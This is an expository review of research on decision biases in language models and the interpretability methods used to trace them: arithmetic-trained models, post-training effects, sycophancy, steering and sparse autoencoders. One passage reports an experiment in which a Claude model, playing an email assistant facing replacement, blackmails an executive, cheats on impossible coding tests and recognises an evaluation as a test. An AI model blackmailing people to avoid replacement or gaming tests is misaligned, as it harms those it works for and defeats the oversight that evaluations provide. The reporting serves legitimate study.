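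A model never trained on human prose would provide a much stronger test of whether biases are copied from human writing. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) built one in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*. It has about 10 million parameters and was trained only on a million calculations, such as 0.5\*100=+50 and 30\*0.79-261\*0.83=-192.93. Its 320-token vocabulary contains only numbers, arithmetic symbols and a few special markers, so it could not represent prose.

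A rational chooser would need these calculations to find the expected value of a gamble or the present value of a delayed reward. The present value is the reward multiplied by a discount factor once for each period of waiting. With a factor of 0.8, $10 received two periods from now is worth 0.8² × $10 = $6.40 today.

Zhu and colleagues made two main sets of sums. In the uniform set, every probability from 0 to 1 and every value from 0 to 300 was equally likely. In the "ecological" set, numbers turned up about as often as they do in life:

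- Probabilities followed a Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution, in which the frequency of *p* is proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]^−0.73. Probabilities near 1% are then about ten times as common as those near 50%.
- Values followed a power law, with frequency proportional to *x*^−0.945. Values near 10 are about nine times as common as those near 100.

The first distribution comes from the English phrases people use for probabilities and the second from payments out of British bank accounts, so some human behaviour entered this set through the numbers. As a control, the researchers made a scrambled version of each set, in which the answer had the wrong sign half the time.

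They then took choices from earlier experiments with people, rewrote them as sums and gave them to the trained model. For each choice, they recorded the model's internal state for the first option, the second option and the difference between them. Finally, they used these three lists of 320 numbers to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicts how many people chose each option.

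The table gives the share of the variation in people's choices that each method explained. "Held out" means the researchers fitted the regression to 90% of the problems and tested it on the rest. This is a fairer test because a regression with so many inputs can fit noise. The first two columns use slightly different measures, so values are best compared within a column.

| Basis of the prediction | Risky choices, all data | Risky choices, held out | Delayed rewards, held out |
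|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, ecological numbers | 70.8% | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic model, uniform numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic model, ecological numbers, scrambled | 61.4% | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Same model, untrained | 21.0% | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, internal states | 66.2% | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, its own choices | 14.2% | not given | not given |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | not given | does not apply |
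| Difference in expected value | 31.6% | not given | not given |
| Neural network trained on human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% | 84.9% |

The arithmetic model predicted people's risky choices better than prospect theory did, and slightly better than the internal states of a model thousands of times larger and trained on a vast amount of text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that language models' biases may therefore come from the training task, the architecture and numerical reasoning, without requiring natural language.

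The experiment doesn't support that last step. The regression was fitted to human choices, so the human pattern came from the regression. Even using the internal states of an untrained model with random weights, it explained a third of the variation in held-out risky choices. Training on arithmetic clearly made the internal states more useful, but internal states can contain useful information that a model's choices don't reflect. In LLaMA-3-70B, for example, the internal states explained 66% of the variation, while the model's own choices explained only 14%.

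The arithmetic model only completed sums and did not choose between options. It gave the exact answer an average probability of 98% on new sums from the ecological distribution. A program that picked whichever option the model calculated to be worth more would therefore have maximised expected value almost every time on sums like these. Maximising expected value explains only 32% of the variation in people's choices, so this method would have shown very little human bias in the model.

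Zhu and colleagues also compressed the model's internal states for single numbers to one dimension and found curves like those of prospect theory, with losses weighing 1.4 times as much as gains. But the model trained on uniform numbers predicted people's choices almost as well with much less human-like curves, so human-like curves can't explain much of the predictive success. The researchers left out trials in which people saw how their earlier gambles had turned out, so their main results don't show how a loss affects the next bet.

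Later work shows that predicting people's choices and choosing like people need separate tests. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a Qwen model trained with rewards to predict choices from the same collection of gambles. Its written reasoning used expected value 6,495 times, risk aversion 5,210 times and loss aversion 1,676 times. This reasoning explains other people's choices and isn't evidence that Qwen is loss-averse in its own. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B's assistant version among gambles with three outcomes, and neither prospect theory nor standard utility theory reproduced the pattern.

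### Biases that post-training adds

An earlier paper from the group that ran the data-swap experiment pointed towards post-training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their assistant versions on three biases, including the certainty effect. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When both probabilities are divided by four, people tend to prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000. The bias score is how much more often a model chooses the $3,000 option when that money is guaranteed.

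The score was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for a version trained on instructions and 0.67 for one also trained on human feedback. It rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5. Part of this increase may come from better comprehension, because a pretrained model that doesn't understand the question and picks at random in both conditions also scores zero. We therefore can't conclude from a low score that a model was unbiased. But in OLMo, the certainty effect went from zero to −0.13 after instruction training, the opposite of the human direction.

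The best-known case of a bias from post-training concerns moral choices. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several chat models and to 285 Americans in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than the people did, a tendency called omission bias. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so their advice could change depending on whether the question was "Should I stay?" or "Should I leave?". On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and from 9.8 to 33.7 in four models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

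Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the pretrained version had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Centaur's results show that further training doesn't automatically produce these biases. Something in the chatbot training did, but the comparison can't identify which part of that training was responsible, and it covers only one model family.

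Human raters may have caused the omission bias by preferring cautious answers, in which case it would have a human source other than text about human choices. The habit of saying "no" is harder to trace to people, who hardly show it. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) also attributes a very different bias, the side models take in international conflicts, to post-training.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models nearly always predict what people do better than the assistants made from them. If post-training regularly added human biases, the assistants should predict better. The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model gave to what the participants did. The pretrained models' advantage was small on average, 0.11 standard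 deviations over models trained on instructions, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

This doesn't contradict the moral-dilemma results, because a model that answers "no" to everything has gained a bias and become less human at the same time. But it makes the certainty-effect results look less typical, or at least out of date, since they come from models released by 2023. Binz and colleagues suggest that newer training for reasoning rewards correct answers and may overwrite human errors that the pretrained model had captured.

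### Preferences for a position or an earlier answer

Some biases have no obvious connection to what people write about choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements did not hold.

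A model that answers "no" both to "Do you approve?" and to "Do you oppose?" may favor the word "no", the position where it appears, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in 1.35 million trials on ten recent models. On a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. Huang's figures imply a score of −0.49 when "no" was printed first. The average, −0.70, is the effect of the word. Half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of position, which here is a preference for the option printed last.

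Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B revealed the third possibility in GPT-5.6-Luna. The model had almost no bias on the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever label meant agreement.

Survey respondents are also sensitive to the order of options, so models' position preferences could have a human source. But copying doesn't easily explain why the preferences differ between models. On the yes–no test, Google's models tended to favour the first option and Claude models mostly favoured the last, while some models' preferences reversed when the labels changed. Huang measured these preferences without tracing their cause inside the models. A gambling study can easily check for them, because a model that prefers the first option will bet more if the prompt always lists betting before quitting.

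*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) examined repeated choices in which players learn about the options from results. The models' overall choice rates resembled people's, but only the models had a strong tendency to follow the most recent results, and this tendency produced their choice rates.

Researchers have measured an internal cause of a related bias, the tendency to stand by an earlier answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven misleading cues on the pretrained and assistant versions of five models. One cue put a wrong answer into the prompt as if the model had already given it. Among the questions where OLMo-2's assistant version either stayed correct or switched to that wrong answer, it switched on about 99%.

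Across all seven cues, the pretrained LLaMA-3.1-8B switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, while its assistant version did so about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed a similar contrast. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the pretrained model switched more often than the assistant. Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter and write some of its pretraining text, which may have made the two stages less distinct. Only questions that a model could answer correctly without the cue were eligible, so the counts exaggerate the contrast if the pretrained models did poorly on prompts written for assistants.

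To find the mechanism, Gupta and colleagues averaged a model's internal states on questions where it had followed a cue to a wrong answer, then subtracted the average for questions where it had not followed the cue. The difference is a direction in the internal state. When they subtracted that direction while an assistant model processed a question, the model gave the right answer in 7–20% of the cases it had previously got wrong by following the cue. Subtracting a random direction of the same strength corrected fewer than 5%. The direction is therefore one cause of the errors, though most of them remained.

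In the case of the planted earlier answer, the pretrained models' internal states were no better than the questions alone at predicting which ones would later cause the assistant to err. Post-training seems to have created this habit. A similar habit could keep a model betting, if a log full of its own bets makes another bet more likely. This remains a guess, because the slot-machine log isn't written as the model's own replies. An experimenter could test it by attributing the same earlier rounds to a different player.

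### Filtering the pretraining text

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes human examples of a decision bias from the pretraining text and retrains the model. The closest work, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), studies social stereotypes using models that other groups had released at many stages of training.

The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence that reverses the stereotype. A score of 50% means no preference. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills, and changed little afterwards. This agrees with the data-swap experiment but differs from the results on moral dilemmas. The two kinds of bias may differ because a model learns associations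 between words as part of learning a language, but practises answering an adviser's yes–no question mainly as an assistant.

Yahia and colleagues also compared the models with their training text. For each pair of sentences, they calculated how much more often the stereotyped words occur together in the text than they would by chance. From early in pretraining, the models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly when its words were more strongly associated in the text. This is a rough form of attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to particular parts of its training data. The result is good evidence for learning from text, but it is a correlation. The method also works best for biases that consist of word pairs. Counting neighbouring words would not capture loss chasing, because it is a pattern across several events.

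The results of removing text were less clear. The researchers compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, and the developers had removed a whole source from some of these mixtures. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores rose on one test and fell on the other. A blend of two collections could also produce a higher score than either one alone. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the comparison used only one training run per mixture. In a separate set of ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points.

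Removing a source such as Reddit is a crude method, because the same associations occur in the other sources. A filter for gambling would need to find particular kinds of passage, and it isn't obvious which ones. Results from Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific writing could be among them. GPT-4o normally gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains. After it read the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion in people, the weight rose to 1.79, even though the paper treats loss aversion as a bias. In another test, an invented experiment on 43 people influenced the models about as much as one on 10,583.

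The prompt with the abstract told GPT-4o to use only the information provided, which may have encouraged it to copy. But if pretraining on psychology papers like this one has a similar effect, filtering out gamblers' stories but keeping those papers would leave part of the bias's source in the training data.

A fair test would compare the filtered model with one trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed, using several seeds of each and identical post-training. Both would then play a slot machine with invented money. If only the filtered models stopped chasing losses, examples in human writing would be the best explanation. If both kept chasing, the result would be harder to interpret, because people also write about generals who send more troops into a lost battle and couples who stay together because of the years they have already been together. A model might learn from these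 stories to pursue losses in general. Ruling this out would require a model trained on no human prose, like the one Zhu and colleagues trained, and this time the model would have to place the bets itself.

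## Reading and altering internal states

Changing a model's training can show where a bias came from, but not how the model produces it. To find that out, researchers record the model's internal states as it computes an answer, then alter them and see whether the answer changes. They use readouts and sparse autoencoders to describe what a state contains, and activation patching and steering to change the state.

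### Readouts

A readout takes an internal state and outputs a prediction. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether LLaMA-3.1-8B represents being behind in the slot-machine game. The researcher runs the model on thousands of prompts, labels each prompt "ahead" or "behind", and saves the 4,096 numbers that one layer produces for each. Multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results gives a score. A fitting program adjusts the 4,096 weights until the "behind" prompts get high scores. The weights form a direction, and the score measures how far a state lies along it.

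If the scores are accurate on prompts outside the fitting data, the state contains information about being behind. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this alone doesn't show the model uses the information when it decides. The temperature of a car's exhaust pipe predicts how hard the engine is working, but heating the pipe won't make the car go faster.

A readout can also be accurate for uninteresting reasons. To detect this, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires comparing it with a readout fitted to random labels, which shows how much the readout can learn by itself, and with the best classifier that uses only surface features of the text.

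In a gambling game, a player who is behind has a smaller balance and has usually played more rounds. A readout that seems to detect an urge to recover losses may only be tracking the balance, a surface feature stated in the prompt. One check is whether the readout still predicts bets among prompts with the same balance.

Walsh and Barkett (2026) met this problem in *Representation Without Control*, a study closely related to loss chasing. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, which is not yet settled, and fewer after a realised loss, when the money has changed hands. Walsh and Barkett wrote 756 pairs of prompts contrasting open and settled outcomes, and ran them through Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They averaged the internal states at layer 18 for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction also separated open from settled outcomes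 on new prompts, including some written by a different model.

The direction did not reliably predict Gemma's wagers once Walsh and Barkett controlled for differences between the prompts, such as topic, the amount at stake and whether the outcome was a gain or a loss. Before these controls, a state one standard deviation further towards "settled" was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. The controls reduced this difference to 5 francs, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Adding the direction while Gemma processed a prompt didn't reliably change its wagers either. The average wager rose slightly whether they pushed the state towards "settled" or towards "open", and the median change was zero.

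The finding that the readout doesn't predict wagers is convincing, but the push's failure to change them is harder to interpret. When Walsh and Barkett separately asked Gemma whether each outcome was settled, a strong push along a slightly different version of the direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. A push that barely changes Gemma's answers about settlement is a poor test of whether settlement affects its bets.

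### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to choose a property before fitting a readout. A sparse autoencoder searches for properties without that choice. It relies on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its states have numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder is a small network that takes a state *h* and approximates it as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

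*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each direction *d* is a feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature in this state. Training makes the following quantity small, where *ĥ* is the approximation:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term penalises inaccurate approximations. The second penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Dictionaries often have 32 times as many features as the state has numbers, which means 131,072 features for a Llama model with 4,096 numbers per state.

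The output is a list of unnamed features that are active on each piece of text. A person or another model labels each feature after reading the passages on which it is strongest. If those passages are about going broke at a casino, the label might be "gambling losses". But the feature could be active on any bad news about money, and it could affect the next word in a way the label doesn't describe, such as by making numbers more likely.

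*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined features in a model that was judging statements true or false. It ranked the features by how much a readout relied on them, and again by how much a small change to each would affect the model's answer. Many features that were important to the readout had little effect on the answer. A smaller group were important to both, which makes them better candidates for causes of the answer.

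Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raised a more basic doubt about whether the dictionaries contain the model's real features. They made artificial states from 3,200 directions they had chosen, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four leading kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. All four mostly found the directions that were active most often, so autoencoders may miss a feature as specialised as loss chasing.

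They then trained autoencoders on real models while keeping part of each autoencoder at, or close to, its random starting values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
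| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The results don't show that every feature is meaningless, because the partly random autoencoders could still learn through their trainable parts. A claim about one feature needs its own evidence, preferably from altering that feature and measuring the effect.

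### Activation patching

Patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail. For example, the last round in the log might be a loss in one prompt and a win in the other, with the same balance in both. Suppose that LLaMA bets 70% of the time after the loss and 30% after the win. The researcher saves the state at one layer and one token of the loss prompt, copies it into the same place while the model processes the win prompt, and lets the model finish. If the betting rate rises from 30% to 60%, that state accounts for three quarters of the difference in betting rate between the prompts. Repeating this for other layers and tokens shows where information about the loss affects the choice.

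A successful patch is evidence of cause and effect, which a readout can't provide. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises also checking that deleting the state destroys the behaviour and that the effect carries over to new prompts. If the prompts differ in several ways, the patch carries all the differences, and the researcher can't tell which one mattered. For example, a loss normally lowers the balance, so in an ordinary game log a patch would transfer both the loss and the lower balance.

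A patch can also create a state that the model never enters by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a state consists of two numbers and all normal states lie within 5 units of (0, 0). The states (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both normal, but replacing the first number of (0, 5) with the first number of (5, 0) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 units from the centre. The model's later layers then receive a state outside their usual range, so their response may not show what they normally do.

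Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and patches based on average differences, shifted real models' internal states away from their normal range. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others can activate a normally idle pathway and produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues demonstrated the harmful kind in constructed examples, so it is unclear how often it misleads researchers in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that one group showed patches could succeed through an idle pathway and another disputed how common this is.

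Some researchers use patching to support the larger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. In this approach, called causal abstraction, they match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's internal state and check that swapping that part has the same effect as changing the variable. For example, the invented shortfall rule from earlier stakes $10 plus half of any amount below the starting balance. If a model follows this rule, some part of its internal state should represent the shortfall. Copying that part from a game that is $40 down into a game at its starting balance should raise the stake from $10 to $30.

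Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under reasonable assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if researchers may match variables to states in any way they like. This test is then uninformative, because a complicated enough matching procedure can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network computes. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear matches, which are weighted sums of the numbers in the state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this approach to explanation and notes that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that represented such a variable non-linearly. That makes the restriction reasonable, though it is still an assumption about how models store information.

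### Steering

Steering changes a state along one direction while the model is running. The direction may come from a readout's weights, or from subtracting the average state on one kind of prompt from the average on another. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the two standard operations. One adds the direction:

*h* ← *h* + *d*·σ·*û*

The other removes it:

*h* ← *h* − (*h*·*û*)*û*

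Here *û* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and σ is the standard deviation of ordinary states along it. The dose *d* is the number of standard deviations to add, and a negative dose pushes the state the other way. The amount of the direction already in the state is *h*·*û*, the sum of the products of the matching numbers in *h* and *û*.

Suppose the state is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The state contains 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units of the direction. With σ = 0.5 and a dose of 2, the researcher adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit and gets (2.6, 1.8), which contains 3 units. To remove the direction from the original state, the researcher subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). This new state contains 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 units of the direction, and the part of the original state at right angles to the direction is unchanged.

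Adding a direction tests whether it can change a choice, and removing it tests whether the choice normally depends on it. Neither test shows what the direction represents. A direction that makes a model bet more could represent an appetite for risk, optimism, the word "bet" or a general tendency to keep going.

Any large enough push to a model's internal state can change its behaviour. If a model quits in 95% of runs, a push that only makes its answers more random will make it bet more often. Researchers therefore need to compare a push in the chosen direction with pushes of equal size in random directions. In a state of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by only about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, so pushing along it moves the state just as far but leaves the property of interest almost unchanged. This comparison may still be too easy to pass, because a model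 may be insensitive to patterns that rarely occur in its states, so comparing with directions for other real properties is a harder test.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, applied checks like these to 17 models. For example, a direction for "Paris" had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo. The Tokyo direction had to do the opposite, and random directions had to do neither. They also chose the layer and steering strength using one set of concepts and tested them on another. In five Qwen3 models, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed, so steering can have specific effects.

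Their other results show that the settings matter a lot. At a layer and strength picked by hand, the pass rate ranged from 25% to 88% across the same models. Increasing a direction's strength increased its effect at first, then reduced it as the output became damaged. The same raw strength moved the state by 12% of its length in one model and 27% in another, so comparing raw strengths between models can be meaningless.

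### Prediction errors in learning tasks

The experiments closest to gambling look for signals that help a player learn from wins and losses. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method for teaching programs by reward, the program estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each step it calculates a prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ·max *Q*(next) − *Q*(now)

*Q*(now) is the estimate for the action just taken, *r* is the reward that followed, and max *Q*(next) is the estimate for the best action now available. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The program then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward and the discounted next estimate. For a single $10 bet on the Gwangju machine, with no further bets, a correct estimate of the return is $9. A win returns $30 and gives an error of +$21, while a loss gives −$9. Neuroscientists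 have linked such errors to dopamine in several species, so finding them in a language model seems like evidence of a human-like reward system.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of learning in Llama 3 70B. In each round of one game, Llama made two left-or-right choices and could get a reward only after the second. It played 100 separate runs of 30 rounds. A temporal-difference learner that took future rewards into account fitted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate ones. A model that just repeated earlier actions fitted worse than chance.

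The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers and searched for features that rose and fell with the learner's prediction error. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and its choices became less like the learner's. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's.

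Similar features also appeared in Llama in two other tasks. When Llama had to predict another player's moves on a five-by-five grid, deleting four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions worse. In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama saw a sequence of places and had to predict the next one. Deleting the best-matching feature reduced its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

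This is better evidence than a readout because removing the features changed what Llama did. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers had searched many features for the best match. Their comparison feature is also a weak control, because setting a rarely active feature to zero barely changes the state. They needed a control that changed the state as much as removing the chosen features did. They acknowledge that they tested one model and trained a new set of autoencoders for each task.

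Recall is an unlikely explanation, because the experiment itself supplied the rewards and the sequences of places. Llama seems more likely to be using a general procedure. The procedure also appears in a task without rewards, which suggests that it has more to do with predicting sequences than with wanting to win. Llama could have learned it from text about people learning by trial and error, or any good predictor of sequences might acquire it. Llama could also need it to play a character, since playing a gambler who learns from results requires keeping track of them.

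In any case, a prediction error isn't itself a bias. A player who used these errors well would learn that each $10 bet returns about $9 on average, and stop. To explain loss chasing, researchers would have to show that the model calculates the errors wrongly or responds to them badly. Later work has the same limitation. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "dopamine neurons" whose activity follows changes in the model's chance of solving a problem. If a paragraph of reasoning raises that chance from 40% to 80%, the prediction error is 0.4 without discounting. Such a signal would be useful for accurate reasoning and doesn't imply a taste for risk.

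### Steering the appetite for risk

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tried to change a model's preferences directly. They first had the assistant version of Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, a new random gamble replaced the rejected one. Gambles that Gemma often kept counted as preferred. The researchers then recorded the model's internal state as it judged the appeal of each gamble, and fitted a regression that predicted the preferences from the states. They used the regression weights as the steering direction.

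The direction was tested on four choices. Two involved gains, such as a sure $3,000 against an 80% chance of $4,000, and the other two were the same choices with losses. Adding the direction made Gemma more likely to take the gamble, and subtracting it made Gemma more cautious. A direction of the same length, made by contrasting words such as "danger" with words such as "safety", had little effect on the choices. This is evidence against the idea that any change of that size would have worked, although the main tests did not include random directions.

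The design leaves some doubt about how large and how specific the effect is. The researchers used the same four gambles to pick the layer with the biggest effect and to report the results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. In the test prompt they print, the gamble is option A. If it always was, a push towards the letter A would look like a push towards risk. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the same method also changed Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 real activities were, where the answers were numbers. But steering worked best at layer 39 for the choices and at layer 8 for the ratings, so the two effects may not come from the same mechanism.

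The push towards risk also changed Gemma's responses on other subjects. One response described taking an extra cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense compared to some other types of theft". This would be expected under role-play, because altering a character should change both its tone and its betting. But a broad representation of risk, used for both gambling and petty crime, would give the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also can't show loss chasing, because each gamble was separate and Gemma had no earlier losses to recover.

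Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared asking for a character with altering a state more directly in *Sparks of Rationality*. They gave the reasoning model Qwen3-4B a choice between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. Without an induced emotion, it nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. The researchers then induced fear, either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by adding a direction for fear to the model's internal state.

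With the fear prompt, Qwen almost never gambled, however good the odds. In its written reasoning, it stayed calm and treated fear as something the user wanted to see. With the added fear direction, its reasoning took on an emotional tone. Qwen gambled less often, but it still gambled more when the odds improved, as frightened people do. People who feel sad tend to mind unknown odds less. Adding the sadness direction had the same effect on Qwen, while the sadness prompt had the opposite effect.

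The prompted behaviour is easy to recognise as exaggerated role-play. The added direction had weaker and less reliable effects, but they were closer to the human pattern. These effects could also involve role-play, since a direction for fear might cause the model to write as a frightened person would, even without an instruction in the prompt. The comparison shows that following a request to act afraid and being in a state associated with fear can produce different choices, but it doesn't show what function the state serves.

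### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's study of emotion, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), is the largest of these investigations and the only one that uses a leading commercial model of its time, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for 171 emotions in the model's internal states. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion without naming it, then averaged the internal states that each set of stories produced. They subtracted the average over all the emotions from each emotion's average to get a direction for that emotion. They also removed patterns common in neutral conversations.

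The directions responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol in otherwise identical messages. The reading for "terrified" was higher for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, particularly just before Claude's reply. During a long programming task, the reading for "desperate" rose when Claude noted how much of its token allowance it had used. This is the study's nearest equivalent to a shrinking balance, but the researchers picked the example from transcripts with high readings.

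In one set of experiments, Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into a preference score for each activity. Activities that produced high readings for "blissful" tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71). The researchers then added emotion directions while Claude read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the readings predicted the effects of steering well (a correlation of 0.85). Walsh and Barkett's results lack this kind of relationship between readings and steering effects.

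The other experiments involved misconduct. In one, Claude played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could pass.

| Change to the internal state | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on one of the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
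| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Each push was only 5% of the state's usual length. Pushes of equal size had opposite effects depending on the emotion and the sign, so general disruption can't explain the results in the table. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so not every unpleasant emotion increased it. The main experiments compare emotions with each other, and a comparison with random directions would have been useful. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

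The researchers also tried to build a readout for a speaker's lasting emotional state, including emotions the speaker was hiding. It had to pick the right emotion out of 15, and its accuracy on new examples ranged from 39% to 83% across five kinds of scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores contained little emotion. It had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues it was trained on, so its accuracy was not good evidence of a lasting emotional state.

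The directions that did work respond to the emotions of users and people in stories as well as those of Claude's own character, and they track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Readings before and after post-training were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude mostly acquired these representations in pretraining, by learning to predict what people and characters would do. They object to dismissing the result as "just" character simulation, because the representations change what Claude does in its work. The findings support both a human source for the behaviour and an internal mechanism.

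That objection is right that the mechanism matters in practice, but role-play remains a good explanation. A model needs an internal representation of anxiety to imitate an anxious writer, and of greed to imitate a greedy gambler. The role-play explanation therefore predicts that such representations exist and that they change behaviour.

A learned rule should change a model's choices without changing the character it portrays, but the results are mixed. When the researchers reduced "calm", Claude's cheating came with capital letters and outbursts, as if it were portraying a different person. When they increased "desperate", it cheated more often, but its text showed no clear sign of emotion. The second result looks more like a rule that acts directly on choices. However, Claude could also be portraying someone who hides their desperation, as people often do in the fiction and memoirs that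 models learn from.

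## What was found inside the gambling models

Lee and colleagues looked for internal causes of gambling in every version of their slot-machine study, but their methods and conclusions changed. In September 2025, they reported that hundreds of features controlled betting in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In November 2026, they reported that they could predict betting modestly well and that a steering experiment worked best on Gemma-2-9B. They did not claim in that version that the models had gone beyond mimicking human text.

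### The 441 features of the first version

LLaMA played 6,400 games for the first version, going bankrupt in 211 and choosing to quit in 6,189. The researchers recorded the internal state of its last seven layers at the final decision of each game, then used sparse autoencoders to convert those states into features. Of the 7,594 active features, 3,365 showed a statistically significant difference of more than 0.3 standard deviations between bankruptcies and voluntary stops. The largest difference was 1.67 standard deviations, for a feature in layer 30.

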